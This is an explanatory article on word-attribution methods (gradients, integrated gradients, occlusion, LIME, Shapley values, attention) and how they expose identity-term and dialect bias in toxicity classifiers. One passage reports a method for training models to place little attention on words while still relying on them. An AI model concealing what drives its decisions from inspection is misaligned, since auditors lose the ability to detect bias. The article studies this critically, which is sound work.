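# Explanation methods for language models and the bias they reveal in text classifiers

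## Text classifiers, bias and explanations

A text classifier is a model that assigns each passage of text a label from a fixed set. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to find abusive comments, and an employer might use one to sort job applications. Since the late 2010s, researchers have found that some classifiers react to words that name a social group and can label a harmless sentence about gay people "toxic". Explanation methods estimate which parts of a text led the model to its label. Most give each word a score, and a high score for "gay" in a harmless sentence suggests that the classifier is biased. Much of the research is about whether such scores are reliable evidence of bias.

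### From tokens to a probability

A classifier must first convert text into numbers. The model splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. BERT, a Google model that many later studies of bias build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018), the model looks up a vector for each token (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version) and adds further vectors that encode the token's position. Twelve layers of computation then revise each vector using all the others, so "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans.

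A special classification token stands at the front of every text, and its final vector, *C*, serves as a summary of the whole passage. One last layer holds a table of weights, *W*, with a row for each label. Multiplying *C* by each row gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p* = softmax(*CWᵀ*)

With only two labels, a single score *f* is enough. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses the sigmoid function, which converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1: *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and every text above it gets the label.

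The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, BERT learned to predict a sample of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia, using the words on both sides. Most of the sampled tokens were hidden. Fine-tuning adds only *W*, then adjusts all the weights on labelled examples, such as comments that people have marked toxic or non-toxic. This took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour per task on specialised hardware. A model like BERT, which reads the whole passage in both directions and outputs vectors, is called an encoder.

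Generative models such as GPT predict each token from the tokens before it. To use one as a classifier, a person writes a prompt ("Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no") and the model writes its answer, often with no task-specific training. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) puts the typical delay at half a second to five seconds, against 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models, and warns that the confidence a generative model states in words is a poor guide to how often it is right. A fine-tuned encoder offers one clear quantity to explain, the probability of a label, whereas a prompted model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the passage. The prompted model can also write out its own reasons.

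### Bias from the data and bias from the labels

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as having unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. An identity term is a word that names or signals a social group, such as "women", "Muslims" or "he". The word "unintended" distinguishes this bias from the kind every classifier has by design, such as a toxicity model scoring toxic comments higher than others.

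Their own case became the standard example. The team worked at Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company, and trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man" because some identity terms were more common in toxic comments than in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, while "atheist" was about equally common in both. In a held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic, so the figures for "gay" imply that more than half of the comments with that word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). A model trained on such data can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity, and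 would learn otherwise only if the data included many harmless uses.

Dixon and colleagues then added harmless uses of the terms to the training data. They chose 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles so that comments with each over-represented term were toxic no more often than comments in general, and they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. They tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". For each term, they computed the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic texts that the model wrongly flags as toxic. The total gap between the terms' rates and the overall rate fell by about 29% with the targeted passages and rose slightly with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. This is good evidence that the imbalance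 caused part of the bias, though most of the gap remained.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They compared the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, with a later one that used this kind of rebalancing. In the first version, a harmless template sentence with the word "homosexual" scored lower than a toxic sentence from the rest of the test set only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the later version, this rose to 91%. On real comments, the improvement was visible in short ones but much smaller across all lengths.

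Those real comments make up Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, according to its page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Jigsaw had crowd workers rate 1,804,875 of the comments for toxicity and label 450,000 for the social groups they mention. Of the comments rated for toxicity, 8% were rated toxic.

Rebalancing the words does not address a second source of bias, the people who label the data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In a widely used set of 24,783 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on this set wrongly flagged 46.3%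 of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English. With a second set of about 100,000 tweets, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Yet on the first set the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE, 94.3% against 87.5%, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it served AAE speakers better.

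All of these rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, but those labels are in doubt. To test them, Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Workers given no extra information judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure was 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the labels for the same words varied with what the workers knew about the speaker. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias with every dataset.

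Dixon's and Sap's teams both used older kinds of neural network than BERT, so their numbers describe the models of that time. Both biases come from the data and the labels, so a better network can learn them too. A method that scores individual words can expose an over-represented identity term, because the term is a single word. Dialect is harder to expose this way because it is spread over many small choices of spelling and vocabulary.

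### Fairness for groups and for individuals

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias, which is a property of the model, from unfairness, which depends on how people use the model's output. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a model that scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If the site instead sends high-scoring comments to its moderators first, the same model may get those comments published sooner than the rest.

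Most fairness measures start from counts of errors. Take an invented classifier that has judged 1,000 comments mentioning group A and 1,000 mentioning group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, passed | 760 | 420 |
| Non-toxic, flagged (false positives) | 40 | 80 |
| Toxic, flagged | 140 | 480 |
| Toxic, passed (false negatives) | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
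| False positive rate | 40 / 800 = 5% | 80 / 500 = 16% |
| False negative rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 20 / 500 = 4% |

Group fairness means equal accuracy or equal error rates across social groups. The invented classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but both of its error rates differ. It is more than three times as likely to flag a harmless comment about group B as one about group A, and more likely to miss abuse of group A than abuse of group B. The pattern resembles the one in the tweets Sap studied. The choice of which rate to equalize depends on whether wrongful removal or missed abuse does more damage.

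A model is individually fair if it behaves the same way on similar examples regardless of the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, 2022). The usual test for text is to swap one identity term for another. If "I am a Muslim" gets a toxicity probability of 0.7 and "I am a Christian" gets 0.1, changing only the group has moved the prediction by 0.6. Researchers measure individual unfairness as the size of this change over many such swaps. A model could have equal error rates across groups and still be individually unfair, for example if it raised the scores of half the sentences about a group and lowered the scores of the other half.

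Both belong to outcome fairness, which judges a system only by its results. Procedural fairness concerns how the system reaches its decisions. Balkır and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that sorts résumés. Its outcomes are fair if, for example, it accepts men and women at the same rate. To be procedurally fair, it should rely on skills and ignore names and pronouns. Explanations are most directly relevant to procedural fairness, whereas nearly all established fairness metrics measure outcomes. How far evidence about one kind of fairness applies to the other is still disputed.

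### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account, in terms a person can understand, of why a model made a prediction. The most common form is a set of attribution scores, which show how much each token contributed to one prediction. Another is the rationale, a selection of words marked as the reason for the label. Both are usually local explanations, meaning that they concern a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as a tendency to give higher toxicity scores to texts that mention a religion.

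Some models are self-explaining, meaning that the explanation is built in. For example, a model might first select words from the text as a rationale and then classify from those words alone. For other models, a separate procedure computes the explanation afterwards, or post hoc. Researchers use these terms differently. Balkır and colleagues class methods that use a model's gradients (how sensitively the output responds to small changes in the input) as "self-explaining" because they require access to the model's internals. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, class the same methods as post hoc because they are applied after the model has made its prediction. The second usage is clearer because it separates when an explanation is produced from what access it requires.

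An explanation may look convincing but be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it agrees with the reasons they would give themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's prediction.

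Suppose a company uses a classifier to mark job applicants as suitable or unsuitable. The company asks its recruiters which words in a rejected application would have swayed them. They point to "no management experience", and the company presents those words as the model's reason. Lyu and colleagues use an extreme case of this sort to show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. The explanation is perfectly plausible because it copies human reasoning, but it is unfaithful because nobody examined the model, which may have rejected the applicant because of the word "she".

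A convincing but false explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a model's prediction of reoffending, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) raises the same concern about legal texts, where an unfaithful explanation can make a biased decision look principled.

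Highlighting a word does not prove that the model relies on it. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to one BERT prediction about the sentiment of a film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model reacted to people's names would have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method. Lyu and colleagues point out that when an explanation highlights a word that should not matter, either the model does rely on that word or the explanation is wrong. If the word is an identity term, the highlight may reveal a real bias or suggest one that the model does not have.

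Jacovi and Goldberg observe that human judgement cannot decide between the two, because people who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need an explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful in some cases, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task than whether it is faithful at all.

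## How each word of a text gets a score

Most attribution methods estimate a word's contribution by changing the word and measuring how much the model's output changes. Gradient methods very slightly alter the numbers that represent the word. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values delete the word, alone or together with others. Attention weights require no such change, because the model computes them while making its prediction.

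An invented classifier is enough to show how much the choice of method matters. It reads "Muslims are vile" and computes the probability that the sentence is toxic:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.7*m* + 0.7*v* − 0.6*mv*

Here *m* is 1 if "Muslims" is present and 0 if it is absent, *v* is defined the same way for "vile", and "are" has no effect.

| Words present | *m* | *v* | Output *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
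| Only "Muslims" | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only "vile" | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last term of the formula makes the effects of "Muslims" and "vile" overlap. Either word alone raises the output to 0.8, and adding the other raises it by only 0.1. This classifier is badly biased, since it would also give 0.8 to "Muslims are kind". Someone who sees only the word scores for "Muslims are vile" would have to infer this bias from those scores.

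### Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For "Muslims" it is

∂*f*/∂*m* = 0.7 − 0.6*v*

When "vile" is in the sentence, *v* is 1 and the gradient is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.1 for "vile" too. In a neural network, the method takes little compute because one backward pass (the calculation from output back to input that is also used in training) yields the gradients for all tokens.

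The main weakness of gradient scores is saturation. In the example, "vile" pushes the output close to its maximum, so "Muslims" can add little. The sigmoid function at the classifier's output also shrinks the gradient of every word. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. All the gradients therefore shrink as the probability approaches 1, and a word in a borderline comment can outscore a more influential word in a blatant one. Taking the gradient of the score before the sigmoid avoids this shrinkage, but the overlap between words such as "vile" and "Muslims" remains.

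Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. "Muslims" has the value 1, so its score is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In a real model, the input is the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for it. The product estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. This estimate assumes the output falls in a straight line, which is true only of linear models. In the example, the two words' scores add up to 0.2, but removing both words lowers the output by 0.8.

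### From a vector to one score per word

A gradient method produces a separate score for each of the 768 numbers in a token's BERT embedding. Researchers then have to choose a formula to combine these into one score for the token. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.6 and −0.6. Their mean is 0, so the token would appear irrelevant. Their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is √0.72, or about 0.85, so the same token would appear important.

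The mean keeps the sign, so it can show whether a token pushes the prediction towards "toxic" or away from it, but positive and negative entries cancel. The L2 norm avoids this cancellation but is never negative, so a word that makes a comment look harmless can score as high as an insult. A high L2 score for "Muslims" shows that the output is sensitive to the word, but finding the direction of the effect takes a further test, such as replacing the word. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) computed several gradient methods both ways and found the L2 versions better at detecting bias, which they attributed to the difficulty of getting the direction right.

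Words that the model splits into several tokens raise the same problem. Suppose a model reads "Islamophobes" as three tokens with scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 0.4, the mean is about 0.13, and the largest absolute score is 0.5. Summing fits the idea of a contribution best, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the sum of several tokens' scores as a prediction of what would happen if all of them were removed. With L2 norms, however, every extra token adds a positive amount, which favors a rare name that the model splits into four tokens over a common one that stays whole. When a comment contained several identity terms, Wang and colleagues used the score with the largest absolute value, and found that sums and averages led to similar results.

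### Integrated gradients and the baseline input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by computing gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′*, an empty or neutral text. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text *x*, averages the gradients on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance between the two:

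IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The baseline in the example is the sentence without either word. At a fraction *α* of the way along the path, both *m* and *v* equal *α*, and the gradient for "Muslims" is 0.7 − 0.6*α*. The gradient falls from 0.7 at the start, where "vile" is absent, to 0.1 at the end, where it is fully present. Its average is 0.4, which is multiplied by the distance of 1 to give a score of 0.4.

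"Vile" gets 0.4 too. The scores add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the output for the full sentence (0.9) and for the baseline (0.1). This property is called completeness, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states it for any function that is differentiable everywhere. It holds for the sum over all the numbers in the embeddings, so scores reported as L2 norms lose it. Integrated gradients also has a property called sensitivity: if a text and its baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature receives a nonzero score. Plain gradients can lack this property when the output levels off before the input reaches the actual text.

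Computers approximate the integral with a sum over equal steps, using the formula in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020). In the example, "Muslims" scores 0.1 with one step (the same as input times gradient), 0.385 with 20 steps and 0.399 with 300. This is consistent with *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), which reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

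Choosing a baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models. No word has that embedding and it doesn't appear in the training data, so the model's output for it may not be neutral. The intermediate embeddings along the path don't match any words either. Other possible baselines are BERT's mask token, which hides words during pre-training, and its padding token, which fills up short texts. Each baseline can produce different scores.

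*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors: the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. If a word is the same in the text and the baseline, the distance is zero, so the word's score is zero regardless of what the model does with it. In the example, "Muslims" gets 0.4 with an empty baseline, 0.1 if the baseline contains "vile", and 0 if it contains "Muslims".

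For a question about bias, a natural baseline would be the same sentence about another group, such as "Christians are vile". Only the identity term then differs from the baseline, so by completeness its score must equal the whole difference between the two predictions. Running the classifier on both sentences and subtracting gives the same number, and researchers already use this swap to measure individual unfairness. Integrated gradients adds information only when several words differ and the difference in predictions needs to be divided among them.

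### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion removes a word and records how far the output falls. If *x*₋ᵢ is the text without word *i*, then

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ)

For "Muslims" this is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. It requires one run of the model for each token, plus one for the full text.

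Like the gradient, occlusion fails when words overlap in their effects. If the last term of the formula were −0.7*mv*, the output would be 0.8 with either word or both, so each word would score 0, even though deleting both would lower the output to 0.1. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same difficulty inside models, where removing either of two parts that do the same job has little effect but removing both has a large one. Hateful comments tend to contain several offensive words, so when an identity term is deleted from such a comment, the remaining words can often keep the output high.

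The other weakness, which is specific to language, is that deleting words can break a sentence. Deleting "Muslims", for example, leaves "are vile". In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) point out that words depend on each other through grammar and meaning, so random deletion produces incomplete texts unlike the ones the classifier learned from. Its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real comments, and some of the 0.1 could be a reaction to broken grammar.

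Replacing a word with BERT's masking token preserves the length of the text and the position of the other words. But the token is used in pre-training, and fine-tuning a classifier normally includes no labelled examples that contain it. Some later methods instead replace the word with plausible alternatives from a language model. Another, Sampling and Occlusion, leaves the word's place blank and uses a language model to vary the words around it.

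### LIME, Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Deleting words in combination can reveal an overlap that single deletions miss. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier around one text. It creates many versions of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. Let *z*ⱼ be a row of ones and zeros that records which words version *j* keeps, and let *π*ⱼ be the weight of that version in the fit. LIME then looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise

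Σⱼ *π*ⱼ (*f*(*z*ⱼ) − *w*₀ − *w* · *z*ⱼ)²

The coefficient of each word is its score. If all four versions in the example count equally, the coefficient of "Muslims" is the average output with the word minus the average output without it: (0.8 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The fitted formula is 0.25 + 0.4*m* + 0.4*v*. It is off by 0.15 for every version and predicts a probability above 1 (1.05) for the full sentence, because a linear formula cannot represent the overlap between the two words' effects. The size of this error is a useful warning, but many presentations of LIME scores omit it.

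The score also depends on how the versions are weighted. Cai and colleagues note that some methods weight all versions equally, while others give more weight to versions close to the original. Suppose the full sentence has a weight of 1, each version with one word missing has 0.5, and the version with neither word has 0.1. The score of "Muslims" then drops from 0.4 with equal weights to 0.22. As the weight of the version with neither word approaches zero, the score approaches 0.1, the result of occlusion.

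Random sampling adds noise to the scores. If the sample left out one of the four versions, "Muslims" would score either 0.1 or 0.7, depending on which one was missing. Larger samples make the scores for a long text more stable, but Cai and colleagues observe that a very short text has too few versions for a good fit. A three-word text, for example, has only eight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues stress that the surrogate describes only one text, so the next comment needs a new sample and a new fit. In their own comparisons, they used between 32 and 256 versions per text.

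Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's output. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and crediting each with the increase it causes. "Muslims" earns 0.7 if it comes before "vile" and 0.1 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which is 0.4. The general formula for word *i* in a text of *n* words is

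*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of the other words and |*S*| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are similar because integrated gradients is equivalent to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, which extends Shapley values to quantities that vary continuously (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023). The two methods agree on the invented classifier because its formula contains only products of on-off switches. They can disagree on a real network because integrated gradients uses partly faded embeddings, while Shapley values use texts with missing words.

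An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, and a comment of 20 words has more than a million. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, estimates the values from a sample. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but a version that keeps *s* of the *n* words gets the weight

*π*(*s*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. For the empty text and the full text the weight is infinite, which means that the formula must match both exactly. With these weights and every subset included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the example the intercept must be 0.1 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.8, and the best fit splits them evenly, 0.4 each. The formula then predicts 0.5 for "Muslims" without "vile", where the classifier actually gives 0.8. KernelSHAP replaces LIME's arbitrary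 weights with principled ones, but it runs the classifier on the same broken sentences.

### One score, two different classifiers

A score of 0.4 is still poor evidence of bias, even though it seems a better answer than 0.1 for a word that can trigger a toxic verdict by itself. A second invented classifier, *g* = 0.1 + 0.8*mv*, reacts only when "Muslims" and "vile" occur together, so it doesn't flag harmless mentions of Muslims.

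| | Classifier *f* | Classifier *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "Muslims are vile" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output for "Muslims are kind" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Score of "Muslims" in "Muslims are vile"** | | |
| Gradient, input times gradient, occlusion | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values, equally weighted LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Score of "Muslims" in "Muslims are kind"** | | |
| All of these methods | 0.7 | 0 |

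On the hateful sentence, occlusion and the gradient give the identity term a low score in the biased classifier and a high one in the classifier that does not flag harmless mentions. The averaging methods do not distinguish the two classifiers. All these scores are correct for the hateful sentence, but the bias affects harmless sentences such as "Muslims are kind", where every method reveals it. A low score in a hateful comment therefore does not show that a classifier is unbiased. Anyone who uses word scores to look for this kind of bias should explain harmless texts, where a false positive would do damage.

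### The dispute over attention

Attention is the step in which a model such as BERT lets each token draw on the others. The model derives three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of all the tokens, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The new vector is the weighted average of the values:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*

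Here *d* is the length of a query or key. The model already computes the weights when it makes a prediction, and they are easy to display by colouring the text. If 60% of the weight falls on "Muslims", the word appears to account for 60% of the prediction. Many researchers presented attention this way in the 2010s.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their main model was an older design, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state (a vector) for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and the model uses that average to make its prediction. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

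Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on film reviews from the website IMDb and around 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. Rankings made by leaving out one word at a time agreed about as weakly with attention, but much better with the gradient. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times per text. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when the original weights had singled out a few words. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original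 value. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the same probability.

This can happen because each hidden state already contains information from the surrounding words. Suppose the states at "Muslims" and "vile" both contain information from the whole sentence, and either would produce a score of 2.2 by itself. Because the weights add up to one, any mixture of the two also scores 2.2, whether "Muslims" receives 90% of the weight or 10%. The sigmoid turns that score into a probability of 0.9. Jain and Wallace also suspected that this sharing of information between words played a role. When they used a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with the gradient on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

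Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without changing the rest of the model, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one of several valid explanations, so finding another did not refute it.

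They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Uniform weights.** They forced the model to weight all words equally. On two news datasets it performed almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one, by the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect). They dropped both datasets, on the grounds that attention cannot explain a prediction that does not need it.
- **Random variation.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For some texts it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
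- **Transplanted weights.** They gave the attention weights to a small network that sees each word without its neighbours. On IMDb it reached 0.905 with the trained model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained an entire model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, though its weights usually differed less from the original than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. In the small network, the adversary's weights reached only 0.700 on IMDb.

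The transplant results, the strongest part of the reply, show that trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task. But a word that is useful to another network is not necessarily responsible for a particular prediction, and the adversarial experiment confirmed that a complete model can make nearly the same predictions with other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may or may not count as explanation, depending on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they cautioned researchers who look to attention for the one true account of a model. An audit for bias needs a faithful explanation, and the two papers disagree less about whether attention provides one than their titles suggest.

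A developer could also deliberately make a classifier seem to ignore gender. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe a method for training models to place little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. They ask why anyone would use attention as an explanation when methods designed to score inputs exist.

### Attention in larger models

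Most of that debate concerned networks with one attention layer. BERT's smaller version has 144 attention heads spread over 12 layers, each with its own set of weights, and there is no obvious way to merge these into one score per word. Averaging them is a problem because models tend to direct much of their attention to tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, so a heavy weight need not mean that a token matters to the verdict. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the usual sinks in BERT are the classification token and the token that separates passages. In LLaMA and other widely used generative models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads. One common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, even when it finds nothing relevant. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues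 (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token is useful to the model.

Another problem arises in later layers. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues that the vectors there have mixed information from different words so thoroughly that it is unclear whether each vector still represents a single word. A weight on the vector at the position of "Muslims" may therefore reflect information from anywhere in the comment.

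In the most direct recent test of attention's effects, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made four small generative models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but two models behaved as before, one showed early signs of getting worse, and the gains and losses in the fourth roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not control it. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because the models were predicting text, not labelling it. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five positions apart, but measured behaviour at distances of 40 to 90.

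Cohen-Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about attention. They learn how much weight to give each attention head. Their method deletes random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effect on the model's output. On new texts, the combined attention scores performed as well as LIME-style surrogates, which need many deletions for every text. A plain average of the heads did much worse, and was quite inaccurate for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. The experiments covered answers and summaries, not toxicity labels, but they suggest that the heads contain useful information that averaging obscures.

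As of 2026, few researchers defend raw attention weights as faithful explanations. Kadem and Zheng consider attention a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that must then be confirmed by intervention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still explains legal predictions by the attention on each sentence, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter, but checks the explanations by removing the highest-scoring sentences. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews and extends work that combines attention with established explanation methods, for example by multiplying the attention weights by their gradients.

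### Computing costs

Wang and colleagues measured the computing resources each method uses on BERT and on Qwen3-4B, a generative model with about four billion parameters. They ran the methods on 200 comments from Civil Comments that mention race, one at a time, on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Method | BERT, seconds per comment | BERT, memory (GB) | Qwen3-4B, seconds per comment | Qwen3-4B, memory (GB) |
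|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 16.6 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.6 | 0.237 | 19.6 |
| Input times gradient | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.236 | 19.6 |
| DeepLift | 0.027 | 0.7 | 0.323 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 | 1.784 | 101.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 | 1.374 | 20.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 | 4.204 | 15.6 |
| DecompX | 0.074 | 7.2 | – | – |
| Progressive Inference | – | – | 0.068 | 15.8 |

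Three of these methods are new here. DeepLift compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the tokens, so it has the same baseline problem. DecompX, which Wang and colleagues applied only to encoders, splits each vector into the parts that came from each token and tracks those parts through the layers. Progressive Inference is for generative models, which process text from left to right. It scores each token by the change in the prediction when the model processes that token. In the invented example, "Muslims" would get 0.7 and "vile" 0.1, and reversing the order of the words would swap the scores.

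On BERT, every method takes a third of a second or less per comment, but the differences add up at the scale of a large website. Explaining a million comments would take about seven hours with gradients and almost four days with occlusion. On Qwen3-4B, the same job would take less than three days with gradients and about seven weeks with occlusion. Integrated gradients is faster than occlusion on both models, but on Qwen3-4B it needed two processors because one didn't have enough memory.

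KernelSHAP's running time depends on how many versions of a text the user chooses to sample, so its place in the table should be treated with some caution. It ran in less than half the time of occlusion, which tries one version per token. It therefore probably sampled fewer versions than the comments had tokens, which is too few to determine a separate score for each token. Estimates close to the true Shapley values would take considerably longer to compute than the table shows.

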